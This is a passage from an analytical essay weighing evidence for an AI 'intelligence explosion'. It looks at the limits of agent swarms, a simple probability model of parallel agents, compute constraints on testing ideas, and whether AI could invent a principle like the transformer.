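Ramez Naam thinks the feedback loop is much weaker than Cunningham and colleagues do. In his September essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he argues that each step in improving AI has diminishing returns, and that full automation wouldn't remove them. He tentatively estimates that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, while Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it is 1.7 times too weak. Since the two calculations differ by a factor of three or more, neither gives a dependable estimate of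 how far away the threshold is.

Naam's second essay is about swarms, large numbers of agents working in parallel. He distinguishes speed from intelligence. A thousand agents can solve a thousand separate problems sooner than one agent can, but he finds that adding agents does much less to make harder problems solvable, and in some experiments the gains seem to level off. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually assume far larger gains. Naam concedes that there are fewer experiments than he would like. He also extrapolates their curves to a billion agents, which is far beyond the data.

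Simple probability explains part of the pattern. If each agent has an independent chance p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of n agents succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each agent independently has a 1% chance of solving a problem, 100 agents have a 63% chance that at least one will solve it. If each agent's chance is one in a million, 100 agents have a chance of about one in 10,000, and it takes a million agents to reach 63%. If each agent's chance is zero, adding more won't help. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so their chances aren't independent and the benefit of adding more should level off sooner. Agents can do better than these figures if they share partial results, but they have to recognise which ones are worth building on.

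The main counterexample is OpenAI's 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The result is widely attributed to a large swarm of agents. Genewein and colleagues describe it as a proof that solutions can "blow up", or become infinite in a finite time, when an outside force acts on the fluid. So a swarm may be able to contribute to a very hard problem, but we can't tell from one success how many agents the proof required, or whether a better model could have found it with fewer.

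The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published Naam's essays on his site, raised a different objection in his introduction. He isn't sure how much the limits of swarms matter while the underlying models keep improving at a steady and impressive rate. In the formula above, a better model raises p. Raising p from one in a million to 1% would do as much as using 10,000 times as many agents. Naam's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that copying today's models would be enough, but it applies less to their successors.

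### Whether AI can produce a new principle

No published evidence so far shows an AI system inventing a new design principle for AI. The most direct outside evidence suggests that current models can't yet do work that important. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR had inside access, so it could judge this better than anyone relying on announcements. But it examined only one company, and McCandlish doesn't specify which contributions METR meant.

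AI systems have nevertheless produced new ideas in other fields. Genewein and colleagues list faster methods for multiplying matrices and improvements to the circuits of production chips, as well as the Navier–Stokes proof. These weren't in any training text, so AI can do more than rearrange what people have already worked out. A program can test whether a multiplication method is correct and count its steps within seconds, and experts can check a proof line by line, whereas a laboratory has to train models, perhaps large ones, to find out whether a new way of training AI is better.

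Compute for these tests could run out long before the ideas do. By You's estimate, OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments in 2024 as for final training runs. If a serious test of a new principle took 1% of the compute for the final runs, all the compute for experiments would be enough for 900 tests, or only 90 if each test took 10%. Tens of thousands of agents could propose far more ideas than that in a day, so a person or a model would still have to choose the few worth testing. Kirgis and colleagues' trials seem to have lacked that kind of judgement.

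Smaller tests might be enough to find some principles. The gap between the scaling exponents of LSTMs and transformers was already clear in Gundlach and colleagues' tiny models. Agents are well suited to training many small models of different sizes and looking for a steeper scaling curve. This search could have found the transformer, though it would miss a method that works only at large scale.

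Researchers could test whether an AI system would have invented the transformer by training a model only on text written before 2017, giving it an LSTM and a modest number of chips, and asking it to find a better kind of network. Success would be strong evidence that an AI system can find an idea as important as the transformer, but failure would be harder to interpret, because a model trained on older and scarcer text would also be worse at programming.

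How much invention matters depends on where future gains come from. Genewein and colleagues attribute most past gains in efficiency to many incremental changes, and agents that handle well-specified problems could produce plenty of those. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, most of the gain came from the transformer and its growing advantage at scale, which would make invention much more valuable. Even then, agents could help by building and testing versions of the candidate principles that LeCun, Silver and others have already proposed. Given the chips, they could do this faster than those researchers' small teams can.
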